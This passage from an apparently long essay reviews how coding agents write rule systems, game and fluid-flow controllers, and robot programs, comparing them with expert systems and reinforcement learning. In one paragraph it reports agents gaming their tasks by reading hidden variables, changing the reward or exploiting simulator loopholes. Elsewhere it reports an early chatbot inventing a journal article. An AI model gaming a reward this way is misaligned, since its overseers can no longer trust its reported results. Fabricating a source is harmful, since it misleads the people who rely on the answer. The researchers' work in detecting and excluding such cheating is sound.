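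**Formalizing.** AI labor comes closest to removing the work of turning a clear statement into code. DEC's maintainers needed months to learn a rule language that a coding agent can write immediately. Choosing what the rules should be about is harder, and an example from Cyc shows how much that choice can matter. Recording separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common types of living thing, would take about 100 million rules. Cyc's staff instead used the biological classification of species and added one rule, which assumes that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. An agent that wrote the 100 million rules cheaply would have produced a worse system. *Major Lessons from This Work* notes that people, too, are tempted to keep adding rules before they rethink the framework.

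**Checking consistency.** Computers began doing part of this checking decades ago. The MYCIN group's software looked for contradictions, where two rules have the same conditions but conflicting conclusions. It also looked for cases where one rule's conditions include all of another's. Whenever the more specific rule applies, the general one does too, and MYCIN counts the same evidence twice. XCON's 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, which a modern computer can compare easily. Agents make such checkers cheap to write for any new system. But consistent rules can still be wrong, and the MYCIN researchers concluded that the best test of a knowledge base is to run it on cases.

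**Updating.** Agents could make most of the 60 changes a week that XCON needed, and this is probably where they would have saved DEC the most money. They would also have to find every other rule that a change affects, which they often fail to do in Cognition's tests. Someone also has to notice that a change is needed. In July 1980 a factory manager mentioned that XCON would be more helpful if it didn't add the missing parts to every incomplete order. The factory wanted to build what it could and ask the customer about the rest. McDermott was shocked, since completing orders was a main reason for building the program. Until then no one had known there was a problem, and fixing it took less than a person-month.

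### Translating written policies into rules

Laws, clinical guidelines and company policies look like the best material for a language model to formalize, because experts have already agreed on a text. Suppose a company's policy is that employees may work abroad for up to 30 days a year with their manager's approval, unless they handle customer data. A model could translate it as

$$\text{allowed} \iff (d \le 30) \land a \land \lnot c,$$

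where $d$ is the number of days, $a$ means that the manager approves, $c$ means that the employee handles customer data, and the symbols $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "and" and "not". The formula looks complete, but the text does not settle whether $d$ includes weekends, whether the year starts in January, or whether an engineer who sees one customer record a month "handles" customer data. The model has to pick an answer to each question, and its choices disappear into the definitions of the variables. Only the people responsible for the policy can say whether they are right.

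Amazon Web Services sells a tool for this kind of work called Automated Reasoning checks. It drafts logical rules from a company's policy document. The customer decides whether the rules match the policy, and can inspect, correct and test them before using them to check a chatbot's answers.

Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, a travel policy has no trusted formal version to compare a model's rules with. Tests help only if the expected answers come from a source other than the model, because if the model misreads the policy and also writes the test cases, its incorrect rules will pass.

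After a user typed a rule, MYCIN converted it into its internal form, translated that form back into English and showed the result to the user for approval. This simple safeguard still makes sense. With RULE200, the user could see that the program had split "gram negative rod" into two separate conditions. The translation back followed a fixed procedure, so it showed what the program had stored. If a language model writes the English version, it may describe the intended rule instead of the stored one. Lenat and Marcus describe similar fixed templates that turn Cyc's formal statements into passable English.

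How much review a translation needs depends on its error rate and its size. If each rule independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a system as large as MYCIN will have four or five wrong rules on average, and the chance that all 450 are right is about

$$0.99^{450} \approx 0.01.$$

At five minutes a rule, an expert could review all 450 in about 38 hours, far less work than six dissertations. XCON's 6,200 rules would take about 520 hours, plus another 260 a year if half of them changed annually. Reviewing Cyc's 30 million would take 1,250 person-years, more than half the labor that went into the whole project. Machine-written rules therefore greatly ease the bottleneck for a narrow system, but at Cyc's scale, reviewing them would become a new bottleneck.

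Errors also build up when a program chains rules together. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that logic can lead to a false conclusion when an argument is long and each step is only usually true, and they report that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were right 99 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all hundred would be right only 37 percent of the time. Cyc reduces this risk by weighing arguments for and against a conclusion, and MYCIN reduced it by using several overlapping rules to support the same diagnosis. Both methods work less well if one model wrote all the rules, because it may have made the same mistake in each.

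### When the model is also the expert

An agent with no specialist to interview and no document to translate can still write rules from what it learned in training, but its mistakes can then become rules. Lenat and Marcus describe one such mistake by an early version of ChatGPT. When a physician asked for the source of an unexpected answer, the chatbot named a real journal and real researchers but made up the article. Current models are much better, but a false rule does more harm than a false answer because the program applies it to every case that fits.

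Defenders of explicit rules can reply that a reviewer can check each rule against a source. MYCIN's knowledge base recorded the author, date, justification and literature references for its rules. Cyc can list every fact and rule behind a conclusion, along with where each came from. A company could require an agent to attach a passage from an approved document to each rule, and reject any rule without one. A simple program can confirm that the passage exists. Deciding whether the passage supports the rule takes judgment, but is much less work than finding the rule.

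This makes false rules easier to catch, but it does little to reveal missing ones. A reviewer who reads 450 correct rules may not notice that a 451st, about a rare but dangerous exception, is missing. XCON's history suggests that such gaps are common, since missing rules caused about a fifth of its reported problems even after the experts had approved it.

Explicit rules can also be hard to check one at a time. The MYCIN researchers declined to publish theirs for physicians and students because the rules "are not readable as text". Many leave out intermediate steps in the reasoning. If a symptom $A$ indicates a condition $A_1$, which causes $A_2$, which suggests a disease $B$, the knowledge base may contain only "if $A$, then $B$". A reviewer can compare that rule with a guideline, but can't tell from the rule alone why it should hold or when it might fail. Asking an agent to write out the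 missing steps would help, and would cost far less than it would have cost the MYCIN team.

Lenat and Marcus suggest using logic and language models to check each other. They would be suspicious of a model's answer that no logical argument supports, and of a conclusion from the rules that hardly ever appears in anything people have written. They report no error rates for this proposal. It should work best when the rules come from documents or specialists, because agreement proves little if the model doing the checking also wrote the rules.

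### Why not let the model answer directly?

A language model with enough knowledge to write the rules might also be able to handle the cases directly, and for a few hundred cases a year that is probably the better choice. The model needs no rule base, it can take account of details that no rule covers, and its developer pays for improvements.

Rules become more attractive as the number of cases grows, partly because they are cheaper to run. An expert can also review a rule once and then rely on it in every case it covers, but has to review a model's answers one at a time. Rules give the same result for the same inputs, and their owner can change one without retraining anything. In some professions, the person who acts on the advice has to understand the reasons for it. MYCIN's builders found that physicians wanted explanations partly because they could be legally negligent if they prescribed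 a drug without knowing why.

A combined system could also fix the problem that helped keep MYCIN out of hospitals. A language model could read the patient's record and fill in the 50 or 60 answers, and the explicit rules could then produce the recommendation. The physician could trace the advice back to the rules and the recorded facts. But if the model misread a laboratory report, the system would apply the rules correctly to a false fact. Someone would have to check the extracted facts for each patient, at least where a mistake could do serious harm.

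## Having a coding agent write the control program

An expert system needs people to supply its rules and judge them. In a game or a simulation, a coding agent can find rules by trying them out and judging them largely by their scores. In 2026 several groups had agents write controllers this way, for tasks ranging from playing arcade games to controlling turbulent flow in a channel.

### How Breakout went from 387 points to 864

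The Breakout program from the opening section began as a testing tool. Weng maintains EnvPool, a software library of game environments, and wanted to check that the games behaved correctly. Running a neural network for every check took too much computation, so Weng asked Codex, then running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to write rule-based players.

A plain request for a strategy that solves Breakout produced a mediocre program. According to *Learning Beyond Gradients*, results improved once Codex had to keep up a whole cycle of experiments:

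1. Probe the game by trying each action and recording what changes.
2. Write detectors that work out the state, such as the positions of the ball and paddle.
3. Write a policy that uses them.
4. Play full games and log every score and setting.
5. Watch replays to find out how the policy fails.
6. Edit the policy.
7. Simplify the code and run regression tests, which check that the new version can still do what the old one did.

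Codex first found the ball, paddle and bricks by their colors on the screen. It then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for values that changed with them, and wrote a policy that read those bytes. The first version scored 99, and an adjusted one reached 387 after about 43,000 steps of play. Three more changes raised the score to the maximum.

| Score | What went wrong | What Codex changed |
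|---|---|---|
| 387 | The ball settled into a repeating path that hit no bricks | After 1,024 steps without points, shift the paddle's target by up to 12 pixels |
| 507 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | For those balls, aim only three steps ahead |
| 839 | Late in the game, the target shift pulled the paddle out of position | Shrink the shift as the ball gets close, and correct for a one-step lag in the paddle |
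| 864 | Nothing: this is the maximum | |

The score of 387 was easy to misread. Weng notes that a human programmer might have kept improving the accuracy of the returns, which were already good. The replay showed that the ball was moving in a loop.

The cure for the loop later caused a failure of its own. With few bricks left, the shifted target could make the paddle miss. Once the player has cleared the first wall, at 432 points, the program therefore turns a shift of $d$ pixels into

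$$d \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{n}{8}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of steps before the ball reaches the paddle. Two steps before contact, a 12-pixel shift has shrunk to 3 pixels. Codex tried many other adjustments at this stage that did nothing.

Codex later replaced the memory reader with one that finds the objects in the screen image, and reached 864 again after 14,504 steps. Weng warns against treating that figure as the number of steps needed to learn from scratch, since the rules came from the earlier version.

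The process is usually less smooth than it was in Breakout. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote programs for six Atari games and revised them after every episode, for 20 episodes a run. Some edits worked as well as those in Breakout. In Pong, one program steered the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the ball's expected height five steps later and made the paddle follow it more closely, and the score rose from −8 to +18. But 72 percent of the 360 episodes scored below the best earlier program in the same run, and 28 percent scored more than a quarter below the previous episode. None of the programs crashed, so the bad edits came from worse ideas rather than broken code. An agent that didn't save and retest its best version would often lose it.

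### Simulated walkers that plan ahead

Ant is a four-legged body in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Its controller must send a command to each of eight joint motors at every step. Codex's first version gave each leg a repeating wave of target angles, with the left and right legs out of phase, and pushed each joint towards its target. That version averaged about 2,290 points. Steering corrections and better-shaped waves raised this to 3,162 within 50,000 steps. A broad search over the settings then found nothing reliably better.

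Codex then added planning. The wave still supplies the basic gait, but at every step the program makes small random changes to the next few motor commands and tests each version in its own copy of the physics simulation. It carries out the first command of the best version, then plans again from the new position. Engineers call this model predictive control. With planning, the Ant program averaged a score of 6,006 over five episodes. A similar program for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, averaged 11,837. Weng places both scores in the range of common results from deep reinforcement learning.

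These programs include a simulator, an advantage that trained networks usually lack. One version of the Ant planner tried 48 candidates of eight steps each, so it simulated 384 steps for every real one. A five-episode test of that version added 5,000 steps to Weng's log of experience, but the planning would have taken about 1.9 million more. A controller outside a simulation has no exact copy of its world to plan with.

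Ahmed and colleagues tested walkers that do not plan. A language model, here Claude Opus 4.8, writes a list of features, such as the body's tilt, its forward speed or a sine wave of the time. A random search then fits a matrix $W$ that turns the features into motor commands:

$$a = \text{clip}\big(W\,\phi(o,t)\big).$$

Here $\phi(o,t)$ is the list of features for observation $o$ at time $t$, and "clip" keeps each command within the motor's limits. The search tries small random changes to $W$ and moves $W$ in directions that raise the score. Since $W$ is a table of fitted weights, the controller is partly learned, but a person can still read what each weight applies to.

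This design scored 3,959 on HalfCheetah, a third of Weng's result. The two projects may have used different versions of the task, but a gap that large suggests that planning accounted for much of Weng's score. Planning needs a good gait to start from, though. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier planner that had the true simulator but no gait and scored only 893.

Some of the walkers' scores are also poor measures of walking, because several MuJoCo tasks give a bonus for every step on which the body has not fallen. The Humanoid controller typically collected 512 points this way and finished 44 centimeters behind where it started. The Hopper controller covered 1.5 meters in 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah has no such bonus, and its controller ran 213 meters.

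Keeping the program's structure separate from its constants allows some repairs without calling the language model again. Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of the game Flappy Bird and, where a program failed, refitted only its constants. This restored full-length play in three of five failures, but reversing gravity required a different program.

### The 342 Atari runs

Breakout and Ant are selected successes. For a wider test, Weng gave Codex all 57 games in a standard Atari set and ran each game three times with the screen image and three times with the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs. No human gave hints during the runs. The instructions barred neural networks and reading the games' source code, and every step spent on probing or debugging counted towards the step total.

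Researchers compare results across Atari games with the human-normalized score,

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{random}}},$$

which is 0 for random play and 1 for the human reference player. After about a million steps, the median game stood at 0.32 for programs that used the image and 0.26 for those that used memory. Both were well ahead of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at the same point. By about ten million steps the programs had reached 0.81 and 0.59, but two implementations of PPO had passed them, at 0.88 and 0.92.

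The result therefore depends on how much training the comparison allows. Ahmed and colleagues found the same pattern on six games. Their programs beat PPO on all six when PPO had 100,000 steps of training. When PPO had 20 million, it did better on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, while the programs still did better on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. A comparison at a small training budget shows that coding agents need less experience, but it doesn't show that they write better players.

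As Weng acknowledges, these budgets leave out the agent's own computation. This omission matters a lot for Atari, because the games run so fast on a modern computer that a million extra steps take very little time.

Results varied widely around the median. The programs did relatively well on Tennis, Bowling and Skiing, but PPO was far ahead on Atlantis, Road Runner and Video Pinball. The method had a more basic problem with Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to make a long series of exactly timed moves before earning any points. In a separate search devoted to this game, Codex brought the character closer to the first key but scored nothing. One of the 342 runs did score 400, but its program plays back a fixed list of 86 moves almost regardless of what happens on the screen. Weng concludes that if-then rules are the wrong form for such a game, and that a better program would need reusable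 sequences of moves, search, long-term memory and ways to recover when a move goes wrong.

### Practice with the simulator's source code

Zhang and colleagues did let their agent read the code of each simulation. The agent was Codex running GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than the one Weng used. It could practice for at most 1,600 episodes per task, and its finished program received only the observations a trained network would.

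The researchers compared these programs with two kinds of reinforcement learner on 16 tasks. A model-free learner works out what to do directly from experience, and a model-based learner also learns to predict how the environment will respond. The learners trained for about 2 million steps on battles from the strategy game StarCraft and up to 10 million on the other tasks, always more steps than the coding agent was allowed.

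The programs beat the model-free learner on 15 of the 16 tasks. The exception was a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, where the programs won 85 percent of the time and the learner won 95 percent. Model-based learners scored higher than the programs on four tasks, including both tasks with a two-legged walker.

The largest reductions in experience came in small grid worlds. In DoorKey, a character has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and gets no reward until it reaches the goal. The agent's programs reached 80 percent success after 1,789 steps on average, while DreamerV3, a leading model-based learner, needed 400,000. That total of 1,789 includes a test of 100 episodes, so the episodes averaged fewer than 18 steps and the program must have worked almost immediately. The agent had little left to learn because it could read how the keys and doors worked. The reduction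 was much smaller on the two-legged BipedalWalker, where the difficulty lies in balance and timing. There the agent needed 529,773 steps and PPO needed 633,333.

Some of the learners that the programs beat were weak. DQN, a later form of the Q-learning method from the opening section, never succeeded in DoorKey, even after ten million steps. Several grid tasks depend on remembering what the character saw earlier, which DQN did badly but the programs could do by storing it in an ordinary variable. For other learners, training may have ended too soon. On one StarCraft map, a single run of the model-based learner first reached an 80 percent win rate at 2,002,383 steps, just before its training ended.

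Zhang and colleagues report that their agent's average cost ranged from $0.91 for a grid task to $26.17 for a task in which several characters coordinate their movements. That makes the building term in the earlier cost model very small, at least where a simulator checks the program. They give no comparable figure for training the learners, and a small network can also be cheap to train on a simple game, so either approach could be cheaper overall.

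### What the source code was worth

In the runs without source code, Zhang and colleagues gave their agents only task descriptions, interface documents and practice. The table gives some of the results. The learner is the model-free one for the first three tasks and the best of six methods for the Kitchen tasks.

| Task | Learner | Program, no source code | Program, source code |
|---|---|---|---|
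| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9 (wins) | 94.8% | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| StarCraft, corridor map (wins) | 0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| BipedalWalker (points) | 208.8 | 236.0 | 295.6 |
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations (score) | 62.5 | 60.8 | 84.3 |
| Kitchen, partial demonstrations (score) | 59.9 | 40.9 | 96.2 |

Access to the simulator's source code raised the score on eight of the 16 tasks with practice, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. Programs written without that access still beat the model-free learner on the same 15 tasks, so reading the code does not explain most of those wins.

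GPT-6 Astra's results might reflect familiarity with these benchmarks, which have been public for years. It could have seen their code and other people's solutions in training. One result is evidence against simple recall of the code. In the grid world FourRooms, each inner wall has exactly one gap. Agents that had read the code used this fact to infer unseen walls, and their programs needed 28.4 moves on average. Programs from agents without the code mapped only what they observed and needed 34.4. An agent that remembered the code would presumably have used the same shortcut. It could still have remembered general strategies, such as retreating between shots in StarCraft.

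Source code mattered far more when the agent could not practice and had only recordings of earlier attempts. In the Kitchen tasks, a robot arm has to complete four jobs, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The recordings show when the arm has finished another job, but not which one. The source code lists the position in which each object counts as done. With that list, an agent could work out which object the arm was moving in each part of a recording, and keep the actions for a burner out of its examples for the kettle. Without the list, the programs did worse than the best learner on both Kitchen datasets. An engineer could probably have written down a short list like this for a real kitchen.

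No such list helped with precise movement. On a scale where 100 is an expert's performance, the programs written from recordings averaged 59.9 on MuJoCo walking and running tasks, while the best learning method averaged 80.6. On Adroit, where a simulated hand hammers a nail, opens a door and turns a pen, they averaged 17.4 and 34.8, respectively.

Many of these programs were hardly rule systems, because the agent often fitted a statistical formula that copies the recorded actions from similar situations. In one walking task, it chose the version that best predicted what the recorded walker did in its more successful stretches. That controller moved backward in at least 67 of 100 test episodes. A controller can accurately predict a good walker's actions from the positions that walker reaches, yet be unable to return to those positions after its own mistakes.

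### Unfamiliar games and human opponents

Tsinghua University's annual programming competition introduces a new game each year, and contestants write programs to play it. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns 12 of these games and 1,920 archived human-written programs into a benchmark called AAArena. The games are public, so an AI model may have seen them in training, but they are far more obscure than Atari games.

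An agent reads the rules and writes a program to play the game. It can then run up to 128 matches against opponents it chooses, with detailed replays, and request up to 16 rankings against the whole archive. Its highest-ranked program counts as its result.

Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in six games. In each of the other six, the highest-placed of the seven models that Yang and colleagues tested finished between second and fifteenth. The fifteenth place was in a game with 200 archived programs, so even there the agent beat most of the human entries. The benchmark has no trained networks for comparison, but it shows that agents can largely replace skilled programmers in writing explicit strategies.

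Agents did worse in games with longer rules. Yang and colleagues measured length by writing the rules in a formal language and counting the elements. Agents came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules and in one of the six with the longest. But length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since by the same count the rules of Go are shorter than those of any game in the set. The six games with longer rules also had more archived programs (1,334 against 586), which makes first place harder to win. Twelve games are too few to separate the effect of rule length from that of the number of archived programs.

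One of the games, Dorado, shows where the gains came from. Two players mine gold, recruit heroes and attack each other's bases. Several heroes at one mine produce no more than the best of them would alone. The agent, running the model GLM-5.3, started in 41st place. It rose to 14th after rewriting its program to spread heroes across the mines, ignore dead miners when counting and keep track of when each mine was open. It then reached third by spending its upgrades on two heroes, and second by making its rule for counterattacks more selective. Between these improvements, it fell to 46th when it tried a fourth hero and to 43rd when it tried a sacrifice ability, and each time it went back to its best version.

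AAArena also includes a version of the test proposed in the opening section, in which agents keep adding labor while researchers watch for a plateau. Yang and colleagues tripled GLM-5.3's budget of matches and rankings in four games where it had done poorly. Its best rank stayed at 17th and 22nd in two games, and rose from 26th to 19th and from 9th to 6th in the other two.

The agent was at least part of the reason for this result, which looks like the plateau Sutton describes. Opus 5.5 did better in all four games on the original budget than GLM-5.3 did on three times that budget. Different information also helped. In the game Miracle, GLM-5.3 had stalled at 26th place while studying its own matches, but a separate run using matches between other players' programs reached 15th. Replacing the detailed replays with a simple record of wins lowered performance in all three games tested.

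### Fluid control on equal simulation budgets

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) applied the method to a problem closer to engineering practice. Coding agents wrote controllers for 13 simulated flows, including the wake behind a cylinder, heat rising through a fluid and turbulence in a channel. Each step requires solving equations of motion, which takes a lot of computation in the larger simulations, so the number of steps is a more meaningful measure of computation here than it is for Atari. The agents and the neural networks were allowed the same number of steps, including those an agent used in runs it abandoned early.

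The best program beat the best network on eight of the 13 problems, matched it on two and lost on three. In the turbulent channel, the program cut drag by nearly 40 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the network.

The result depended heavily on which agent wrote the code. On a scale where 0 is the network's score before training and 1 is the best network's score, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.13 over the seven smaller problems. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.98, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.88, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.50. GPT-5.5's tokens cost about $12 per problem.

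A thin film of liquid running down a wall shows what these controllers look like. Waves grow as the film descends, and five jets push on it to keep it flat. Each jet has sensors just upstream. The program reduces their readings to one number, $\sigma$, that describes the shape of the approaching wave. The command for a jet is then roughly

$$a_t = 0.84\,a_{t-1} + 0.16\,(-0.35\,\sigma_{t-11}).$$

The minus sign makes the jet push against the wave, and the first term keeps the command from changing abruptly. The delay of 11 steps gives the wave time to travel from the sensors to where the jet can affect it. No one had told the agent to include a delay. When the researchers went from five jets to ten, the agent kept this structure and changed four constants, including the delay, which went from 11 steps to 8. Its program eventually beat the best network again.

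Giving the agent more measurements did not always help. When Garnier and colleagues gave an agent measurements from the whole flow around a cylinder instead of from a few sensors, its best program scored −0.33, worse than the −0.12 it had scored with the sensors. A network that used the original sensors scored about 0. They suggest that the extra measurements gave the agent too many possible rules to search through.

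They also had to stop the agents from cheating. They discarded any program that read hidden variables, changed the reward or copied the simulation to look ahead, a rule that would probably have excluded the planner in Weng's Ant program. Without such limits, they warn, an agent may exploit loopholes in the simulator instead of finding a usable controller. Weng ran into this problem too in a first-person shooting game, where early versions of Codex's program used the map and special rules for particular starting conditions. The final version had to do without them.

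### Which tasks suit explicit control

Agents write good controllers when a few measurements describe the situation and a few mechanisms determine what happens next. A line of code can express the landing point of a ball, the shape of a wave or the number of miners at a mine. It also helps when the agent can watch a replay of its failure, as in Breakout or Dorado, because a final score alone rarely reveals the particular mistake.

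Explicit programs have their clearest advantage over reinforcement learning when rewards are rare but the rules are known. Zhang and colleagues removed the rewards for damaging or killing enemies on four StarCraft battle maps, leaving only a reward for the final result. The model-free learner never won a battle because it had almost nothing to learn from. The programs still won every battle on three maps and 56 percent on the fourth, since the coding agent could work out from the source code what winning required. An agent that knows the goal can still fail when reaching it takes a long chain of exactly timed actions, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

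Explicit control works less well for walking and handling objects. A gait or a grip depends on many numbers that have to be right together, and small errors change the situations the controller must handle next. Agents do better when they can practice, and better still when they can plan with an accurate simulator or use a search to set the numbers. The more a controller relies on these aids, the less its performance comes from the rules the agent wrote.

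The experiments provide the least evidence about recognizing things in the real world, because most of them made recognition easy. Ahmed and colleagues used existing software to turn each Atari screen into a list of objects, and the grid worlds in the study by Zhang and colleagues represent the contents of each square as symbols. Codex could find the Breakout ball by its color because the color never changes. For robots, Weng proposes leaving perception to small neural networks and using code for rules, tests and safety limits.

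## Robot programs and machine-written reward functions

A game program can read positions from memory or find a ball by its color, but a robot has to work out where things are from camera images, and its gripper can slip or knock something over. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of AI-written code, identifies the gap between symbolic code and unpredictable physical movement as the main bottleneck in controlling robots with programs.

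Coding agents can write both control programs and reward functions for robots. A control program directs the robot's actions, such as finding a cup, moving the arm and closing the gripper, so at least part of the robot's skill is in the code. A reward function is used only to train a neural network, which then controls the robot. Writing either one used to require a skilled engineer, but only control programs would count as a revival of hand-built AI.

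### Turning commands into programs

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model translate plain-English commands into short Python programs. The prompt names the functions the robot offers, known as primitives, and gives a few example commands with matching code. One primitive might report where an object is, and another might pick it up and put it somewhere. Given the command to stack the blocks in the empty bowl, the system works as follows:

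1. The model writes a program that looks up the empty bowl and the blocks and puts them in a list, with the bowl first.
2. The program passes the list to a stacking function that does not exist yet.
3. The software finds the missing function and asks the model to write it.
4. The new function goes through the list and uses a pick-and-place primitive to put each object on the one before it.

If the new function calls another missing one, the software prompts the model to write that one too. On 37 robotics coding problems, filling in functions this way raised the best model's pass rate from 81 to 95 percent.

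In a simulation of blocks and bowls on a table, Liang and colleagues compared their programs with CLIPort, a neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On familiar multistep tasks, the programs succeeded 97 percent of the time and the network 79 percent. The network did better on familiar tasks that needed precise placement, such as laying blocks in a diagonal line, succeeding 97 percent of the time compared with 89 percent for the programs. With new instructions and new objects or places, the network almost never succeeded, while the programs succeeded on 80 percent of the multistep tasks and 62 percent of the precise placement tasks.

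These programs relied on a trained detector to find objects and on a pick-and-place function that people had supplied. They could do only what such functions allowed, and no detector at the time could recognize, for example, whether a path was "bumpy". It was hard to tell how much of the success came from the language model and how much from the engineers who had prepared its tools.

### Taking the human-made functions away

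In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving models less and less help. Twelve language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote programs for seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms and handing an object from one arm to the other. There were 100 trials per task at each level of help. In the four basic levels, a model had to write its whole program in one attempt.

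| Level | Functions the program can call | Source of object positions |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level, such as "find a grasp for the red cube" | Exact data from the simulator |
| S2 | High-level | Camera images, processed by perception networks |
| S3 | Low-level, with examples of how to use them | Camera images, processed by perception networks |
| S4 | Low-level, without examples | Camera images, processed by perception networks |

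For comparison, seven of the researchers, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote programs using the same functions. Their programs succeeded 88.5 percent of the time on average, but they had tested and revised them at length before the final trials. The programs for lifting or stacking cubes took them less than a day, while those for inserting the peg or handing over an object took two to three weeks. At the $100 an hour assumed in the earlier cost example, three weeks of work would cost $12,000 for one task.

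The models' average success fell at every step from S1 to S4, and at S4 none matched the human programs. A high-level function hides many decisions that the model otherwise has to get right. To pick up a cube at S4, the program must ask a perception network to mark the cube in the image and then work out where the marked pixels are in space. For a pixel in column $u$ and row $v$, at depth $z$ from the camera, the position is

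$$x = \frac{(u - c_x)\,z}{f_x}, \qquad y = \frac{(v - c_y)\,z}{f_y},$$

where $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the center of the image and $f_x$ and $f_y$ describe the lens. These coordinates are relative to the camera, so the program has to convert them to the robot's frame of reference. It then has to choose a grasp, find joint angles that put the gripper there, approach from a safe height, close the gripper and lift. A mistake anywhere can ruin the attempt.

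Crashes in low-level programs explain only part of the fall in success. Some of these programs ran without errors but moved the arm to the wrong place. When Fu and colleagues left coordinate conversions out of the toolkit for a real robot, the models almost always wrote their own and sometimes got them wrong.

High-level functions also limit what a program can do. With low-level functions, one program for wiping up a brown spill used a vision model to mark a point on it, then a second network to outline the area around that point. If the pointing failed, the program searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". A fixed function for finding objects would not have allowed these steps.

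### How much feedback and extra computation restore

Fu and colleagues then let the models see what their programs had done and write more code during the same trial. Printed output and error messages helped most models. Adding raw camera images gave worse results than text alone, perhaps because models had seldom learned to reason together about code and pictures of physical actions. Results were best when a separate vision model wrote a description of what had changed since the last step. With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions than it had in a single attempt with high-level ones.

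The strongest system, CaP-Agent0, also has nine helper functions that Gemini 3 Pro distilled from the models' successful programs, and it combines nine candidate programs into one before acting. Using only low-level functions and these helpers, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

This does not show that the agent programs as well as the researchers. Their programs ran once from start to finish, while the agent could look at a failed grasp and try again. Its helper functions also came from earlier successes on the same seven tasks. They did not come from the tasks in a separate test, where a wheeled robot had to find and pick up an object. The agent picked up a radio in 56 percent of 25 trials and a soda can in 72 percent. The human programs succeeded in 36 and 72 percent, and a model's single-attempt programs in 24 and 32 percent. Feedback therefore made up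 most or all of the single-attempt programs' shortfall on these tasks, but it took longer. In cube stacking with high-level functions, one trial took Gemini 3 Pro 20 seconds with a single program and 114 seconds with repeated feedback and visual descriptions.

Reinforcement learning can also improve the model that writes the robot programs. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by rewarding it when its programs succeeded in simulation. Before training, when told to stack a red cube on a green one, it often wrote programs that moved the gripper to the green cube and opened it without first picking up the red one. On a real robot arm, its programs succeeded at stacking in 3 of 25 trials before training and 19 after, while a human-written program succeeded in 21. People can read the resulting programs, but the improvement is in the model's weights.

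### Comparison with trained robot models

The main learned alternative is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0 with three of these models on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters familiar household tasks by swapping the positions of objects or changing the instruction. For example, an instruction to put a moka pot on the stove might name the frying pan instead. π₀.₅ performed best of the three models.

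| Task group | New positions: π₀.₅ | New positions: CaP-Agent0 | New instructions: π₀.₅ | New instructions: CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 17% | 22% | 1% | 18% |
| Goal | 38% | 26% | 0% | 17% |
| Spatial | 20% | 12% | 1% | 14% |

CaP-Agent0 did clearly better than π₀.₅ with new instructions, while π₀.₅ did slightly better on average with new positions. Neither performed well enough to be useful in a kitchen. On individual tasks with new positions, π₀.₅ tended to succeed almost always or never. It put the cream cheese in the bowl 98 percent of the time but never turned on the stove, which suggests it was repeating movements from training that still worked for some tasks. CaP-Agent0's perception network confused a can of alphabet soup with a can of tomato sauce, and its arm often knocked over nearby objects because none of its tools planned movements around them.

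Those results are already out of date. In October, *CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores on the same three groups of tasks. CaP-Agent0 averages 18.2 percent. The original π₀.₅ averages 12.8 percent, down from 97 percent on the unmodified tasks, and further reinforcement learning brings it to 56.2 percent. OpenRUA, in which Claude Opus 5 writes the code, reaches 91.8 percent without calling a trained movement model. The systems differ in their tools and test procedures, which could explain small gaps between their scores but not the rise from 18 to 92 percent.

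OpenRUA succeeds, but it is expensive, at $8 to $22 per attempt. In the cost model, an agent that writes fresh code for every attempt shifts expense from building the system ($B$) to running it ($r_E$), so a thousand attempts would cost $8,000 to $22,000.

Fan and colleagues' own system is much cheaper to run. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model small enough to train at modest cost, first on examples generated with GPT-6 Astra and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. The model writes code using 22 low-level functions for perception, measurement and movement, with no ready-made function for grasping or placing. After each movement, the software returns data on what physically happened, such as how far the arm moved and why it stopped. On held-out LIBERO tasks, the success rate rose from zero to 55.4 percent after the first training stage and 73.8 percent after the second. On LIBERO-PRO,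 the success rate was 78.5 percent and each attempt cost an estimated 3 to 6 cents, excluding the perception services.

The training carried over better to some robots than to others. The model solved 83.3 percent of tasks on a simulated single arm it had not trained on, but only 22.6 percent on one two-armed benchmark and 0.8 percent on another, where the arms also had a shorter reach.

### Programs that run without a language model

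In the experiments described so far, a language model directs the robot while it works. Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, tested the arrangement closest to traditional engineering. They gave an agent $20 of model use to write a program for a type of problem, then froze the program and tested it on 100 new examples without the agent.

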